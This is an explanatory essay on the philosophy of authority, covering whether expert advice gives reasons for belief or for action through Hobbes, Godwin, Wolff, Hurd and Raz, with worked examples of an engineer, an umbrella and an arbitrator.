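# The authority of experts: does expert advice give reasons to believe or reasons to act?

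## What are reasons for belief, reasons for action and authority?

Philosophers of law, politics and knowledge study the authority of experts, which concerns what changes for a person when someone who knows more tells him what he ought to do. Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of authority. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Authority* (2004) describes a theoretical authority as someone whose judgment is a reason to adopt a belief, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. Expert advice is hard to classify because it comes from a person with knowledge but concerns what to do. In *Challenging Authority* (1991), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd holds that advice gives reasons only for belief, and that laws can have no more authority than advice.

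Suppose a burst water main has washed out part of the foundations of a block of flats. A structural engineer inspects the damage and tells a resident that the building is unsafe and that nobody should go in. A fire officer then arrives and orders the same resident to stay out. The resident wants to go in to get his medicine from the kitchen.

The engineer's advice changes what the resident has reason to believe. It doesn't change the foundations, and any danger they posed already counted against going in before she spoke. The officer's order doesn't change the foundations either, and if the resident already believes the engineer, he may learn nothing new about them from it. Yet most people would say that the order changes his situation. Going in for the medicine was already rash, and now it would also be disobedient.

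### The kinds of reason

A reason for belief counts in favour of holding something true, and a reason for action counts in favour of doing something. One fact can be both. A widening crack in a wall, for example, is a reason to believe that the wall may fall and a reason to stand somewhere else. An engineer's report that a building is dangerous is clearly a reason to believe that it is. It is harder to say whether the report is also, in its own right, a reason to stay out. The danger is already a reason to stay out, so adding the report as another seems to count the same thing twice.

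The engineer described the building and also said what people ought to do. Hurd treats that second part of her statement as evidence too. When a theoretical authority makes a claim about right action, the hearer gets a reason to believe that there are reasons to act as she recommends, other than her having said so.

This account depends on the difference between the reasons there are and the reasons a person is aware of. A resident who has not noticed the crack has a reason to stay out and does not know it. In Hurd's example, someone advises a friend to take an umbrella. Every reason to take it (the rain, the prospect of getting wet) exists before anyone speaks, and the advice only makes it more probable that those reasons hold. A person can also believe there is a reason when there is none. If the engineer has misread a harmless crack, the resident is sensible to stay outside, but the danger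 he is avoiding does not exist. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the same encyclopedia, explains a related distinction that philosophers draw between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts.

So far, every reason has counted for or against going in: the danger against, the medicine for. The resident weighs these first-order reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz added second-order reasons, which are reasons to act, or not to act, on other reasons. The important ones here are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, illustrates the idea with an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The inconvenience to the motorist and the possible ill will between army and citizens are real reasons against taking the car, but the soldier should not act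 on either, because weighing them was the officer's job. But if the owner needs the car to stay alive, the soldier has to take that into account.

An order is also supposed to be a content-independent reason, which means that, within limits, it is a reason because someone gave it, whatever they ordered. The fire officer could have sent the residents to the car park or to the school hall, and either instruction would have been a reason to go there. Raz uses the term "protected reason" for a reason to do something combined with an exclusionary reason not to act on contrary reasons. The fire officer claims to give the resident a protected reason, made up of a new reason to stay out and a reason not to act on his wish for the medicine.

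Not everyone accepts that authoritative directives exclude other reasons. According to the encyclopedia's entry on authority, some theorists take a directive to be only an especially forceful reason. The two views give different results when small reasons add up, though the disagreement can otherwise look verbal. Besides the medicine, there might be a passport, a laptop and a hungry cat to fetch. If the order is only a forceful reason, enough such reasons will outweigh it, but if it excludes them, no number of them will. Even on the second view, a child calling from the third floor would count in full, because no sensible officer's order would exclude that. People seem to think the order excludes the laptop, but are perhaps less sure about the cat.

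### Counsel and command

The contrast between the engineer and the officer is an old one. Thomas Hobbes devoted chapter 25 of *Leviathan* to it, complaining that people confuse advice with orders because both come in the words "do this". By his definition, a speaker who commands expects no reason for compliance beyond his own will, while one who counsels draws his reasons from the benefit to the hearer. His examples come from Scripture. The instruction to go into the village and fetch an ass is a command, since the disciples do it because their master wants it done. "Sell all thou hast" is counsel, since the one who does it will have treasure in heaven.

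Hobbes concluded from this that a command can oblige a man, for instance when he has covenanted to obey, but counsel cannot, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". If he covenants to follow someone's counsel, the counsel becomes a command.

The definition needs repair. Hobbes thought that a man who commands aims at his own benefit, but the fire officer gives a real order for the resident's good. Ignoring advice can also hurt people other than the hearer. If a step in the wrong place could bring the wall down on the shop next door, the resident may well have an obligation to stay out. A defender of Hobbes can reply that the danger to the shopkeeper, not the engineer's word, obliges the resident, which is close to what Hurd says about advice in general. Owens objects that the definition fails to tell commands from requests, because a person who makes a request also offers his will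 as the reason. Despite these objections, commands and advice still differ in where the reason comes from. The force of a command depends on who gives it, whereas the consequences that a counsellor mentions would matter whoever mentioned them.

Hobbes still valued expert advice. He thought that in most business the best counsellor is the one with the most experience of it. But where infallible rules exist, "as in engines and edifices", he thought no amount of experience could equal the advice of someone who has learned the rule. The structural engineer would easily have qualified as such an adviser, though her advice would still have been counsel.

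### Being an authority and being in authority

The political philosopher Richard Friedman drew a similar distinction between being "an authority" and being "in authority". Benjamin McMyler (2014) explains in *Theoretical Anarchism* that, on Friedman's account, a person is an authority when she has special access to an independent order of facts. She is in authority when an established and agreed procedure gives her the job of deciding a course of action about which people would otherwise disagree. There may be no correct answer for her to know before she decides. McMyler imagines a group that must choose which side of the road to drive on and puts one person in charge of choosing. Neither side is the right one until she chooses it.

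The two standings often go together. Richard Dagger (2018), in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, observes that anyone who holds office in the Society for American Baseball Research will almost certainly be an authority on baseball. But people also gain positions of authority through inheritance, election or parenthood, which require little or no mastery of any subject. The fire officer probably knows a good deal about unsafe buildings, but the order would still count as an order if the officer were new to the job and knew far less than the engineer. The engineer's opinion would be worth just as much if she had retired the day before.

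McMyler reads Friedman as allowing that some practical authorities may only be "an authority", directing other people's actions because of what they know, without any procedure that put them in charge. On this reading, the distinction between being "an authority" and being "in authority" does not quite match the distinction between theoretical and practical authority. Much of the dispute about experts is over whether knowledge alone could ever give someone practical authority. Hurd is one of the few philosophers who have wanted to reduce practical authority to theoretical authority. Most have not, because, as Dagger says, parents would then have authority only if they had the relevant expertise.

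Authority of either sort differs from power. Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defines authority as the right to command and, correlatively, the right to be obeyed. Power is the ability to compel compliance. A thief with a gun can force his victim to hand over a wallet, but he has no right to it. A government that sends a tax bill claims a right to the money. Even people who evade the tax partly acknowledge that right when they speak of "cheating" the government, a word nobody uses for keeping money from a thief.

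A de facto authority claims a right to rule and has some degree of acceptance from its subjects, whether or not it has the right. A legitimate authority has the right it claims. Dagger gives the example of an impostor who secretly takes a rightful ruler's place. His subjects may accept him completely, but he has no right to rule. The same can happen with supposed experts, since a whole street may believe an engineer with forged qualifications and ignore a competent one.

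Convincing people is also different from getting them to obey. For Wolff, to obey is to do what someone says because he says it. If a man hears an order and sees that he ought to do the thing anyway, he has not strictly obeyed, since a friend or his own conscience could have shown him the same thing. By that standard, a resident who stays out for fear of arrest is not obeying the fire officer, and neither is one who stays out because seeing a fire engine has convinced him that the engineer was right.

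### The puzzle

Obedience in this strict sense makes authority puzzling. Suppose the resident has heard everyone out and still thinks, all things considered, that two minutes in the kitchen are worth the risk. How can it be reasonable for him to stay outside because someone told him to? The order makes a difference only when he disagrees with it, and then obeying means acting against his own view of what is best.

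William Godwin, whom the Stanford encyclopedia's *William Godwin* (2000) calls the founder of philosophical anarchism, discussed the problem in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). The chapter *Of Obedience* ranks kinds of obedience by how willing they are. The purest is acting on one's own conviction, or "private judgement". Next comes what Godwin calls confidence, as when a man who wants a well has no time to learn how to dig one and works under the direction of someone who knows how. The last is obeying to avoid a threatened penalty.

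Godwin considered a habit of confidence more degrading than submission. A man who gives way to force can still think what he likes about it, just as he might run south to escape a wild beast when he had meant to go north, but a man who commits his conscience to another's keeping has stopped thinking and becomes a ready tool for whoever is best at deceiving him. Godwin thought confidence appropriate only where the other person's advantage is obvious and one cannot be expected to acquire the skill oneself. He believed that everyone can understand questions of general justice, and that governments decide questions of this kind. He would therefore give some deference to a well-sinker but none to a government, with which he would merely comply where force or prudence recommends it.

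Godwin's view is nearly the opposite of Hurd's on one point. He wrote that confidence can never strictly give knowledge, and that its proper use is in actions on which someone must decide at once. On this view, the resident does not come to know that the building is unsafe when the engineer tells him so, but he is right to act on her word. That is a severe standard for knowledge. John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that much of what people know rests on appeals to the authority of experts, and that for a layman "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

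Wolff's version of the puzzle rests on the duty of anyone with free will and reason to take responsibility for his actions, which involves trying to work out what he ought to do. He may listen to advice, but he has to determine for himself whether it is good. He can learn about his moral obligations from others only as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by following the argument, and never as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of what they cannot see. The resident can accept the engineer's statement that the foundations have gone as he would an explorer's report, but whether anyone should go in is at least partly for him to judge.

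Wolff's anarchist can still do as others say. In Wolff's example, the captain of a sinking ship gives orders for manning the lifeboats, and everyone else obeys. The anarchist goes along because disobeying would add to the confusion, and he would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and people had obeyed. He treats the order as a circumstance to take into account, like the weather. McMyler describes the anarchist as treating directives merely as reliable indicators of what to do, like the readings of ordinary instruments.

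*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* sets out the anarchist's argument in three steps: a practical authority's directive creates a duty to obey, subjects have a duty to act autonomously, and a subject who obeys fails to act autonomously. If the duty of autonomy is fundamental and nothing overrides it, nobody can have a right to be obeyed, and Wolff concluded that the concept of a legitimate state appears to be empty.

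The problem with this argument is that it applies to much more than government. Wolff grants that a patient who puts himself in his doctor's hands gives up autonomy over his treatment, and that this can be reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. He then needs to explain why a citizen may not reasonably do the same with a government. Godwin's explanation, whatever its merits, was that well-sinking takes training and justice does not, but it is less clear what Wolff's would be.

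Hurd states the puzzle without appealing to a duty of autonomy. Reason requires people to act on the balance of reasons available to them, but a government has authority only if it can command them to act in ways that may not fit that balance as they see it. Obedience therefore looks irrational. However, the reasons a person sees may not be the reasons there are, and Raz answers that people can sometimes do better by the reasons that apply to them if they follow an authority than if they rely on their own judgment. Who is right matters to anyone who acts on expert advice. A patient's private doubts still count against the doctor's word if that word is one more piece of evidence, but may not count at all if it replaces the patient's judgment. A benefits clerk whose computer has marked a claim as probably fraudulent faces the same question, and must also consider whether a computer's output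 could ever be more than evidence.

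## How does Hurd separate advice from requests and commands?

Hurd starts with a driver who waits at a red light at two in the morning, although he can see that the road is empty. If the light were advice, he could decide it was bad and drive on, and if it were a request, he could turn it down. Hurd thinks drivers wait because they take the light as a command. To find out whether it makes sense to take it that way, she compares how advice, requests and commands affect the hearer's reasons, and she matches each with its own kind of authority.

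With X as the speaker, Y as the hearer and A as the action, her definitions come to this:

- X has theoretical authority for Y if and only if X's stating that Y ought to do A gives Y a reason to believe that there are content-dependent reasons for Y to do A.
- X has influential authority over Y if and only if X's trying to get Y to do A gives Y a new, content-independent reason to do it.
- X has practical authority over Y if and only if X's stating "Let Y do A" gives Y a new and sufficient content-independent reason to do it.

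A content-dependent reason comes from the merits of the action, not from someone's having said to do it. Rain, for example, is a content-dependent reason to carry an umbrella. Under all three definitions, a person has authority only if his words actually give the hearer the kind of reason that the definition specifies. Someone whose orders create no reasons has no practical authority, even if he claims it. Hurd can therefore define practical authority and then argue that nobody could have it, because obeying would be irrational.

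Read literally, the definition of theoretical authority would include even a stranger who comes in with a wet coat and says "take an umbrella", because he gives his hearer some reason to believe that an umbrella would be useful. But in her discussion Hurd has in mind someone more reliable, who is better placed than the hearer to judge what the hearer should do.

### The umbrella

Hurd uses the example of taking an umbrella to illustrate both advice and a mother's command. She illustrates requests with someone asking a friend for help, but the umbrella example works for requests too. Suppose a son is about to leave the house. He thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and he hates carrying an umbrella. A weather forecaster might advise him to take one, his sister might ask him to, or his mother might order him to. Neither his sister nor his mother knows more about the weather than he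 does.

| What the son considers | Before anyone speaks | The forecaster advises | His sister asks | His mother orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 30% likely | 90% likely | 30% likely | 30% likely |
| Rain would soak him, which he would hate | Counts for | Counts for | Counts for | Counts for |
| The umbrella is a nuisance | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against | He is not to act on this |
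| Someone has told or asked him to take it | Nothing here | Not a reason to take it | A new reason, weighed with the rest | A new reason, enough by itself |

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose a soaking is 10 points bad and carrying the umbrella is 4 points bad. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, the umbrella spares him an expected 3 points, which is less than the 4 points of carrying it, so he leaves it at home.

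The forecaster's advice changes only the top line. At 90 per cent the umbrella saves him 9 points, and he takes it. He uses her advice in a separate piece of reasoning about the weather: she advises an umbrella, she is usually right, so it will probably rain. He then uses that conclusion to decide what to do. If he also wrote "she advised it" in the bottom line, he would be counting the rain twice. If he had already looked out of the window and seen a downpour, her advice would have made no difference.

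Hurd holds that advice leaves the balance of reasons unchanged, even though the son has gone from leaving the umbrella to taking it. She is counting all the reasons there are, whether or not he knows of them, and the forecast has not added any. As Hurd points out, it doesn't change the objective chance of rain either, so the percentages in the table can only be the son's own confidence. But when she calls obedience irrational, she measures it against the reasons a person is aware of, and the two balances are easy to confuse.

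Giving advice can also change the facts. If the forecast leads people to buy every umbrella in town, the son has a new reason to take his own, since he won't be able to buy one later. But that reason comes from the shortage, and he would have it even if a rumour had caused it. Hurd (2005), in *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn’t)*, treats rules in the same way. She lists many reasons to keep to them, for example that other people rely on our doing so and that children who see an adult jaywalk may copy him when it isn't safe, but the bare fact that there is a rule is not one of them.

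The sister's request gives the son another reason to take the umbrella without changing his view of the weather. If her asking is worth 2 points to him, the case for the umbrella rises from 3 to 5 and he takes it. If he had a hurt wrist that counted 6 points against carrying it, he could refuse, and she might be disappointed but could not accuse him of disobeying. Hurd observes that someone who makes a request can properly answer "why should I?" with "because I asked you to". A forecaster who answered "because I advised you to" would sound odd, since the son wants to hear about the rain. Hurd adds that theoretical authority cannot explain how people respond to beggars, whose need is often obvious before they speak.

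Some philosophers doubt that even a request creates a wholly new reason. Ehrenberg (2024), in *You Might be an Anarchist if*, describes a "trigger" theory, which he traces to David Enoch, on which a legal directive only activates a conditional reason that the person already had. In the umbrella example, the son would already have had a reason to take the umbrella if his sister asked, and her request would meet that condition. I think most readers would agree that Hurd's contrast with advice still holds, because the request gives him something to weigh that he did not have to weigh before. But "new" in her second definition then means less than it seems to.

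The mother's order also gives the son a new reason to carry the umbrella, but it changes how he may treat his reason against carrying it. The umbrella is still a nuisance, but he is no longer to act on that, so he has no reasons to weigh against each other. On a cloudless day, "because I told you to" may be his only reason to take the umbrella, and his mother still means it to settle the matter.

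Hurd's formal definition of practical authority requires the new reason to be "sufficient" and does not mention excluding other reasons. In the surrounding text, she explains that the reason suffices because the command bars the hearer from acting on contrary reasons. Without this explanation, a robber who says "hand over your wallet" might seem to have practical authority, since he gives his victim a new and sufficient reason to comply and could have demanded the watch instead. He doesn't have it, because the victim is free to weigh the threat against the contents of the wallet, even though the threat will weigh more.

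### What the speaker has to intend

Hurd had partly explained a year earlier, in *Sovereignty in Silence* (1990), why asking for something should create a reason when advising it does not. She argues there that only a full act of communication can give someone a content-independent reason. The speaker must intend a response, and must intend the hearer's recognition of that intention to be a reason for responding.

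One of her examples of a failure to do this is Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. The head gives Salome excellent grounds for believing that John is dead, and Herod's wish that she believe it adds nothing to them. In another example, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner, but his plan depends on the detective not recognising this intention.

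So requests and commands require a speaker with the right intentions, which evidence does not. A neighbour who comes in dripping gives the son as good a reason to expect rain as the forecaster does, without meaning to tell him anything. But if the son overhears his sister muttering that she wishes he would take the umbrella, he learns what she wants even though she has not asked him to take it.

Advice resembles an order in one respect. Within limits, the son should believe the forecaster whether she predicts rain or sunshine, much as he is supposed to do what his mother says whatever she decides. Hurd still calls the basis of theoretical authority content-dependent, because the forecaster has that authority only to the extent that she can tell what reasons the son really has.

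### The psychotherapist

The son needed the forecaster to tell him about the weather, but not to tell him that he disliked getting wet. Hurd thinks other people can also have theoretical authority about our own likes and feelings. Friends often claim to know us better than we know ourselves, and sometimes they do. In Hurd's example, a psychotherapist tells a patient that his behaviour towards his parents comes from latent anger, and advises him on how to deal with them in future. If the patient takes this seriously, he is treating the psychotherapist as an authority on his own unconscious emotions.

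As with the umbrella, the advice only points to reasons the patient already had for behaving differently. Hurd writes that the patient has sufficient reason to change once he combines these with a desire to be rid of his hostility.

The therapist example is harder for Hurd than the umbrella example. The son already disliked getting wet when he heard the forecast, but the patient could hardly have wanted to be rid of an anger he didn't know he had, so he may have the desire that completes his reasoning only because the therapist spoke. Hurd could reply that the patient always wanted to get on with his parents and that the therapist has shown him what stands in the way. That seems right for many patients, but if a patient was content with things as they were, the therapist seems to have changed what he wants as well as what he believes. Even then, the therapist's advice would have caused the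 new desire, and causing a desire is different from being a reason in its own right.

### Irrational to ignore, but not binding

If advice adds nothing to the reasons for an action, it cannot by itself create an obligation. Hurd accepts this but also holds that ignoring good advice may well be irrational. These claims are consistent, because a person who disregards a reliable forecaster for no reason is handling his evidence badly, but whether he is obliged to do anything depends on the reasons the evidence is about.

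Suppose a doctor tells a father that his daughter's rash is infectious and that he should keep her home from nursery. On Hurd's account, whatever obligation the father has to the other children existed before the doctor spoke. His ignorance of the infection excused him for sending her in, and the doctor has removed that excuse. If he sends her anyway and other children fall ill, he has wronged them and their parents, but not the doctor. Disobeying a legitimate order, by contrast, might wrong the person who gave it.

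Suppose the doctor was mistaken and the rash was only prickly heat. If the father ignored her and sent his daughter in, nobody was in danger, but he was still irrational, since he had no way of knowing that. Many people would say he also did something wrong, because parents owe it to one another not to take such risks with other people's children. If they are right, some obligations depend on the evidence a person has, and a doctor who changes the evidence also changes those obligations. Hurd could still say that the evidence changes them, not the doctor's say-so, because a laboratory result would have had the same effect. But it would no longer be quite true that the father's obligations were settled before the doctor spoke.

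### Recognising an authority without being one

All of this assumes that the hearer can tell who is worth listening to, but recognising an expert might take an expert's knowledge. Hurd compares this problem to looking up a spelling in a dictionary, which can seem to require already knowing how to spell the word. People do manage to use dictionaries, by trial and error, and Hurd thinks they can identify theoretical authorities by asking about two things other than the advice itself.

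The adviser must be properly motivated to get the answer right, and she must have better resources for judging the matter than the hearer has. The resident of the damaged block of flats could ask who is paying the structural engineer and what would happen to her if she lied. He could also ask what training she has and how long she spent looking at the foundations. He can find out all of this without knowing how much weight a foundation will bear. Hurd makes a similar point about science, where people can describe the conditions for good research without being able to do it.

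Good motives are unnecessary if an institution can make up for bad ones. Hurd's example is the adversarial trial, in which neither side seeks the truth but the rules are supposed to bring it out. *Sovereignty in Silence* extends this to legislatures. Public choice theorists, who apply the assumptions of economics to politics, expect legislators to vote in their own interests. Hurd replies that even a selfish legislator has to defend a bill as serving the public interest, and that courts then interpret the statute as if it had a public purpose. She draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who believed that fair procedures tend to improve the substance of laws. She admits that his critics doubted this, and quotes Grant Gilmore's prediction that in Hell "due process will be meticulously observed".

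Capacity, for Hurd, takes more than cleverness. A good observer of moral questions has experience of similar cases, admits past errors, can enter into opposing points of view, and has enough information without being overwhelmed by it. A legislature may do well by this standard because it has many members with different outlooks and ample means of gathering information.

These conditions break the circle, because a person can check an adviser's motives and resources without first checking her conclusions. They are less help in choosing an adviser. A sincere astrologer wants to get the answer right and has decades of experience and many charts, but to see that the charts are useless, his client has to know something about the stars or keep a record of his predictions. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but moral advice can't be checked this way. The list of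 a good moral observer's qualities also assumes some moral views, such as that empathy helps people to see what is right, so a person who doubts those views will not accept the list as a neutral test.

### The change of terms in 1999

So far, "theoretical authority" has covered every source whose statements are evidence about what to do. Hurd (1999) uses the phrase more narrowly in *Moral Combat*, where she now calls the whole family "epistemic authority" and divides it into advisory and theoretical authority. She keeps the terms "practical authority" and "influential authority", though she considers a weightier form of influence than a sister's request. One chapter examines the claim that laws give reasons for obedience in all but the most exceptional cases.

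Advisory authority belongs to people. In *The Limits of Advisory Authority* (1999), a chapter of the book, Hurd describes a theory that treats laws as advice from lawmakers with moral expertise. Theoretical authority in the new sense belongs to the law itself. A law has this authority if it enables people to act morally more often than they otherwise could, whatever its makers believed or intended. Most of the experts discussed so far, including the forecaster, the engineer and the therapist, have what Hurd called theoretical authority in 1991 and advisory authority in 1999. From here on, "theoretical authority" has its older, broader sense unless otherwise noted.

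A surgical checklist shows why someone might want the distinction. Suppose a hospital committee wrote it mainly to satisfy the hospital's insurers, and no member knew much about surgery. If surgeons who follow the checklist still make fewer mistakes, they have good reason to consult it. But the drop in mistakes would be a poor reason to admire the committee, and a surgeon unsure about a step would learn little by asking what the committee had meant.

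Hurd wants the same freedom for law. *A Defense of Theoretical Authority* (1999), the following chapter, places authority in legal texts rather than in their authors. The theory therefore need not credit lawmakers with moral expertise, and judges can interpret a statute without reconstructing what its authors intended. Hurd does not deny that some people have advisory authority, but she thinks it is the wrong model for law.

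In *Sovereignty in Silence*, Hurd had already treated statutes as natural signs of moral facts, more like storm clouds than messages, but she still defended their reliability by looking at the legislators and their institution. On the 1999 definition, good motives are no longer a condition of authority. They may be a clue that a law is reliable, but a law has authority if and only if it helps people to act rightly, whatever the motives behind it.

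That makes results matter more and the source matter less, which suits the surgeons, whose mistakes can be counted. A citizen who wants to know whether a law helps people act morally has a harder task, because he needs some independent idea of what acting morally would be. Hurd's 2005 essay gives him some indirect evidence. She argues that customs have lasted through the repeated experience of many generations, and that courts test each side's arguments against the other's. In that essay she calls social and legal rules "relevant sources of moral advice", although on her 1999 terms a custom that nobody in particular devised could have theoretical authority but not advisory authority.

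## Why does Raz think an authority's word can replace a person's own judgment?

Raz holds that a directive normally binds a person if he would act better on the reasons he already has by following it than by relying on his own judgment. This test looks much like the one Hurd adopted in 1999, which is whether a law helps people to act morally. But Hurd treats a law that passes the test as good evidence about what people ought to do, while Raz thinks such a law can replace their own weighing of the reasons.

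Raz called his theory the service conception because he thinks authorities exist to help the people under them act on reasons those people already have. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes two problems Raz wanted to solve. One, which is close to Wolff's, is how anyone can have a duty to subject his own will and judgment to another person's. The other is how a person can give people new duties merely by expressing an intention to do so. Raz replies that someone has this power over others if those others have sufficient reason to be under duties at his say-so, and most of the theory is about when they do.

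### The arbitrator

Raz's main example is two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by his decision. Suppose a builder has put a new roof on a house and the roof leaks. The builder wants his full price of £6,000, but the owner thinks he has earned only £3,000. The arbitrator reads the contract, inspects the roof and awards £5,000.

Before the arbitrator decided anything, the owner already had reasons to pay more or less, such as the price in the contract, the leak, and the skylight she asked for halfway through. Raz's dependence thesis is that authorities should base all their directives on reasons like these, which apply to their subjects independently of the directive and bear on what the subjects should do in the circumstances. An arbitrator who favoured whichever party he liked better would violate it. The thesis is about how authorities ought to decide, and many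 of them decide badly. It also allows them to consider more than their subjects' interests, since paying the builder fairly may be bad for the owner and still be what she has most reason to do.

The normal justification thesis is about why the owner should accept the result. According to Raz, the normal way to establish that someone has authority over her is to show that she will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her apart from his directives if she accepts those directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow the reasons directly. She knows little about roofs and will save £3,000 if she can persuade herself that this one is bad enough, so she will probably pay something closer to what she owes if she goes by the award.

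Raz's preemption thesis is that when an authority requires an action, that fact is a reason to do it that "should exclude and take the place of some of" a person's other reasons, rather than just being added to them. It replaces the reasons against the action that the authority was supposed to consider. For the owner, the leak is one of these reasons, so she should no longer hold back money because of it.

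Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, explains how Raz derives preemption from each of the other two theses. If the arbitrator did his job, the £5,000 award already reflects the leak, so an owner who weighs the leak alongside the award counts it twice. And if she will do better by following the award than by following her own judgment, she gets that benefit only by letting the award replace her own estimate. If she instead splits the difference between her figure and the arbitrator's, she will offer £4,000. If the builder does the same, he will demand £5,500, and they will still be £1,500 apart.

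The double-counting argument proves less than Raz needs, however. Hurd avoids counting twice by treating advice only as evidence, and the owner could do the same with the award. She could use it to correct her opinion of how bad the leak is, then decide based on the leak alone. She would count nothing twice, and the award would not replace her judgment. To rule this out, Raz has to show that people who keep adjusting a better judge's decisions will do worse than people who simply follow them. Whether that is true depends on how often the adjusters and the judge are each right.

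The example may also mislead because the owner promised to accept the award, and a critic could say that her promise alone binds her. Raz gives consent a much smaller part in the authority of governments. Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that Raz thinks people can validly consent only to an authority that would be legitimate without their consent, although consent may make the difference for one that nearly qualifies. A government therefore has to pass Raz's test without a promise like the owner's, which makes the arbitrator's authority much easier to justify.

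### What preemption leaves alone

The owner may still think the award is too high, and may tell the builder so, because preemption limits only the reasons she acts on, not the ones she thinks about. It also excludes only reasons against paying, so she may pay out of fondness for the builder. Ehrenberg argues that authorities hardly care which reasons people act on. A mother may tell her child to keep away from the stove because he will get burned, because it will hurt and because she is his mother, without minding which reason he acts on. Ehrenberg therefore thinks that the law claims only a right to people's compliance, and that people themselves replace their own reasons with the law's directives when they accept its authority.

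Reasons outside the arbitrator's remit, such as an emergency operation for the owner's son, keep their ordinary force, just as the motorist's life did when the soldier came to confiscate his car. Raz also allows the parties to challenge a decision if the arbitrator was drunk or took a bribe, or if important new evidence unexpectedly emerges. But the owner is still bound if the arbitrator simply got the figure wrong. Raz accepts that legitimate authorities make mistakes and thinks people should conform even then. If only correct awards bound her, she would have to work out the right figure herself before she knew whether to pay, and the arbitrator would have been no use.

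Some mistakes are obvious without redoing the work. In Raz's example, if exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, perhaps by only a few pence. A total that is wrong by thousands may look plausible until someone does the sum again. Raz leaves open whether clearly mistaken directives are binding. He points out that an authority could still do its job even if they were not, because people can notice a clear mistake without going through all the reasons again. The size of the mistake doesn't matter, so an owner who suspects that the arbitrator has made a very large error, but could confirm it only by rehearing the whole case, should still pay.

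### Deciding for oneself

It is sometimes more important for a person to make her own decision than to make the best one. A woman's sister may be such a good judge of men that she would probably pick her a better husband than the woman would pick herself, but few people would conclude that the sister has authority over whom she marries. Raz therefore set a second condition for legitimate authority in 2006, which he had already put forward in 1989 in reply to a critic. This independence condition requires that the matter be one on which it is better for the person to conform to reason than to decide for herself without an authority's help. Kirby relates the condition to the value Raz places on autonomy, by which people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose.

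Most regulations easily meet this condition. Placani imagines the board of a yacht club banning inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in water toys gives up nothing important by letting the board decide, and she cares that somebody runs the club properly. The rule binds her even though it contains no explanation of what is good about a marina without the toys. If she valued making the decision herself as an exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that point.

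Raz concedes that the value of being right and the value of choosing for oneself can be too different to compare. When they are, he accepts the uncomfortable result that nothing determines whether the person is subject to the authority. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one could face a similar problem. The doctor may predict the effects of each treatment far better than the patient can, but the choice also depends on what kind of life the patient wants.

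### Authority over some people and not others

The normal justification thesis compares an authority's judgment with a particular person's on a particular matter, so Raz concludes that the same government can have authority over one citizen and not over his neighbour. In his example, a man with wide and reliable knowledge of cars, and an unimpeachable moral character, may have no reason to accept the government's authority over whether his own car is roadworthy. His character matters as well as his knowledge, because a skilled mechanic might talk himself into driving on worn tyres to save money. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) describes another of Raz's examples, a pharmacologist who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take, but should still defer to it on subjects she knows no more about than anyone else.

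Raz (1985) concludes in *The Obligation to Obey* that even a just state has no general right to obedience. The extent of the obligation varies from person to person, and it never covers all of the law. He imagines using tools at work that could injure passers-by. The experts who wrote the safety regulations know far more about such tools than he does, so he has a duty to obey the regulations. He says the same of the rules on car maintenance, so someone who understands cars may not have the duty that most drivers have.

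He would not escape the obligation in Raz's next case, which is about barbecues. So many people have barbecues in the countryside that one fewer would make no difference to the damage. Then the government bans them except in a few places. Because the ban might reverse the trend, each visitor now has a new reason to obey it. A distinguished ecologist has that reason too, since she could never have persuaded everyone else to stop, however much she knows about plants.

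Raz also thinks that people can have an obligation to obey where the government has no authority. He disagrees with its policy on nuclear power, but thinks he should not block the roads to the construction sites, because doing so would encourage others to break the law and so undermine a fairly just government's ability to do good. That does not give the government authority over him on nuclear power, since a foreign state could have the same reason not to interfere. The car expert might have good reason to send his car for its official inspection, perhaps because the police cannot tell it from a neglected one, without accepting that the inspectors know better than he does.

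### Can people tell who has authority over them?

If authority varies so much, people need some way to tell when they are under it. Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects. Someone who follows a person without reliable grounds for thinking him legitimate may do well, but only by luck, and an authority is meant to be better than luck. For Raz, it is enough that a reasonable inquiry would show that the person or body meets the conditions, even if not everyone carries one out. How thorough that inquiry should be depends on how much is at stake.

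Placani doubts that people can meet this requirement. One of her objections uses Raz's own distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to treat an authority as legitimate, because they will do better that way, but not a reason to believe that it is legitimate. This seems the weakest of her objections. If an authority is normally legitimate because people do better by following it, then learning that they do better gives them a reason to believe it is probably legitimate. But she is right that Raz does not treat his conditions as sufficient in every case, so an authority could meet them without being legitimate.

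Her other objections are harder to answer. When nothing determines whether it is better to be right or to choose for oneself, nobody can know that the independence condition is met. Raz also never fully explains what "right reason" is, although people have to judge whether the authority brings them closer to it. The owner of the roof can find out how often other surveyors who looked at the work agreed with the arbitrator's past awards, but citizens who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether a government's record on it is good.

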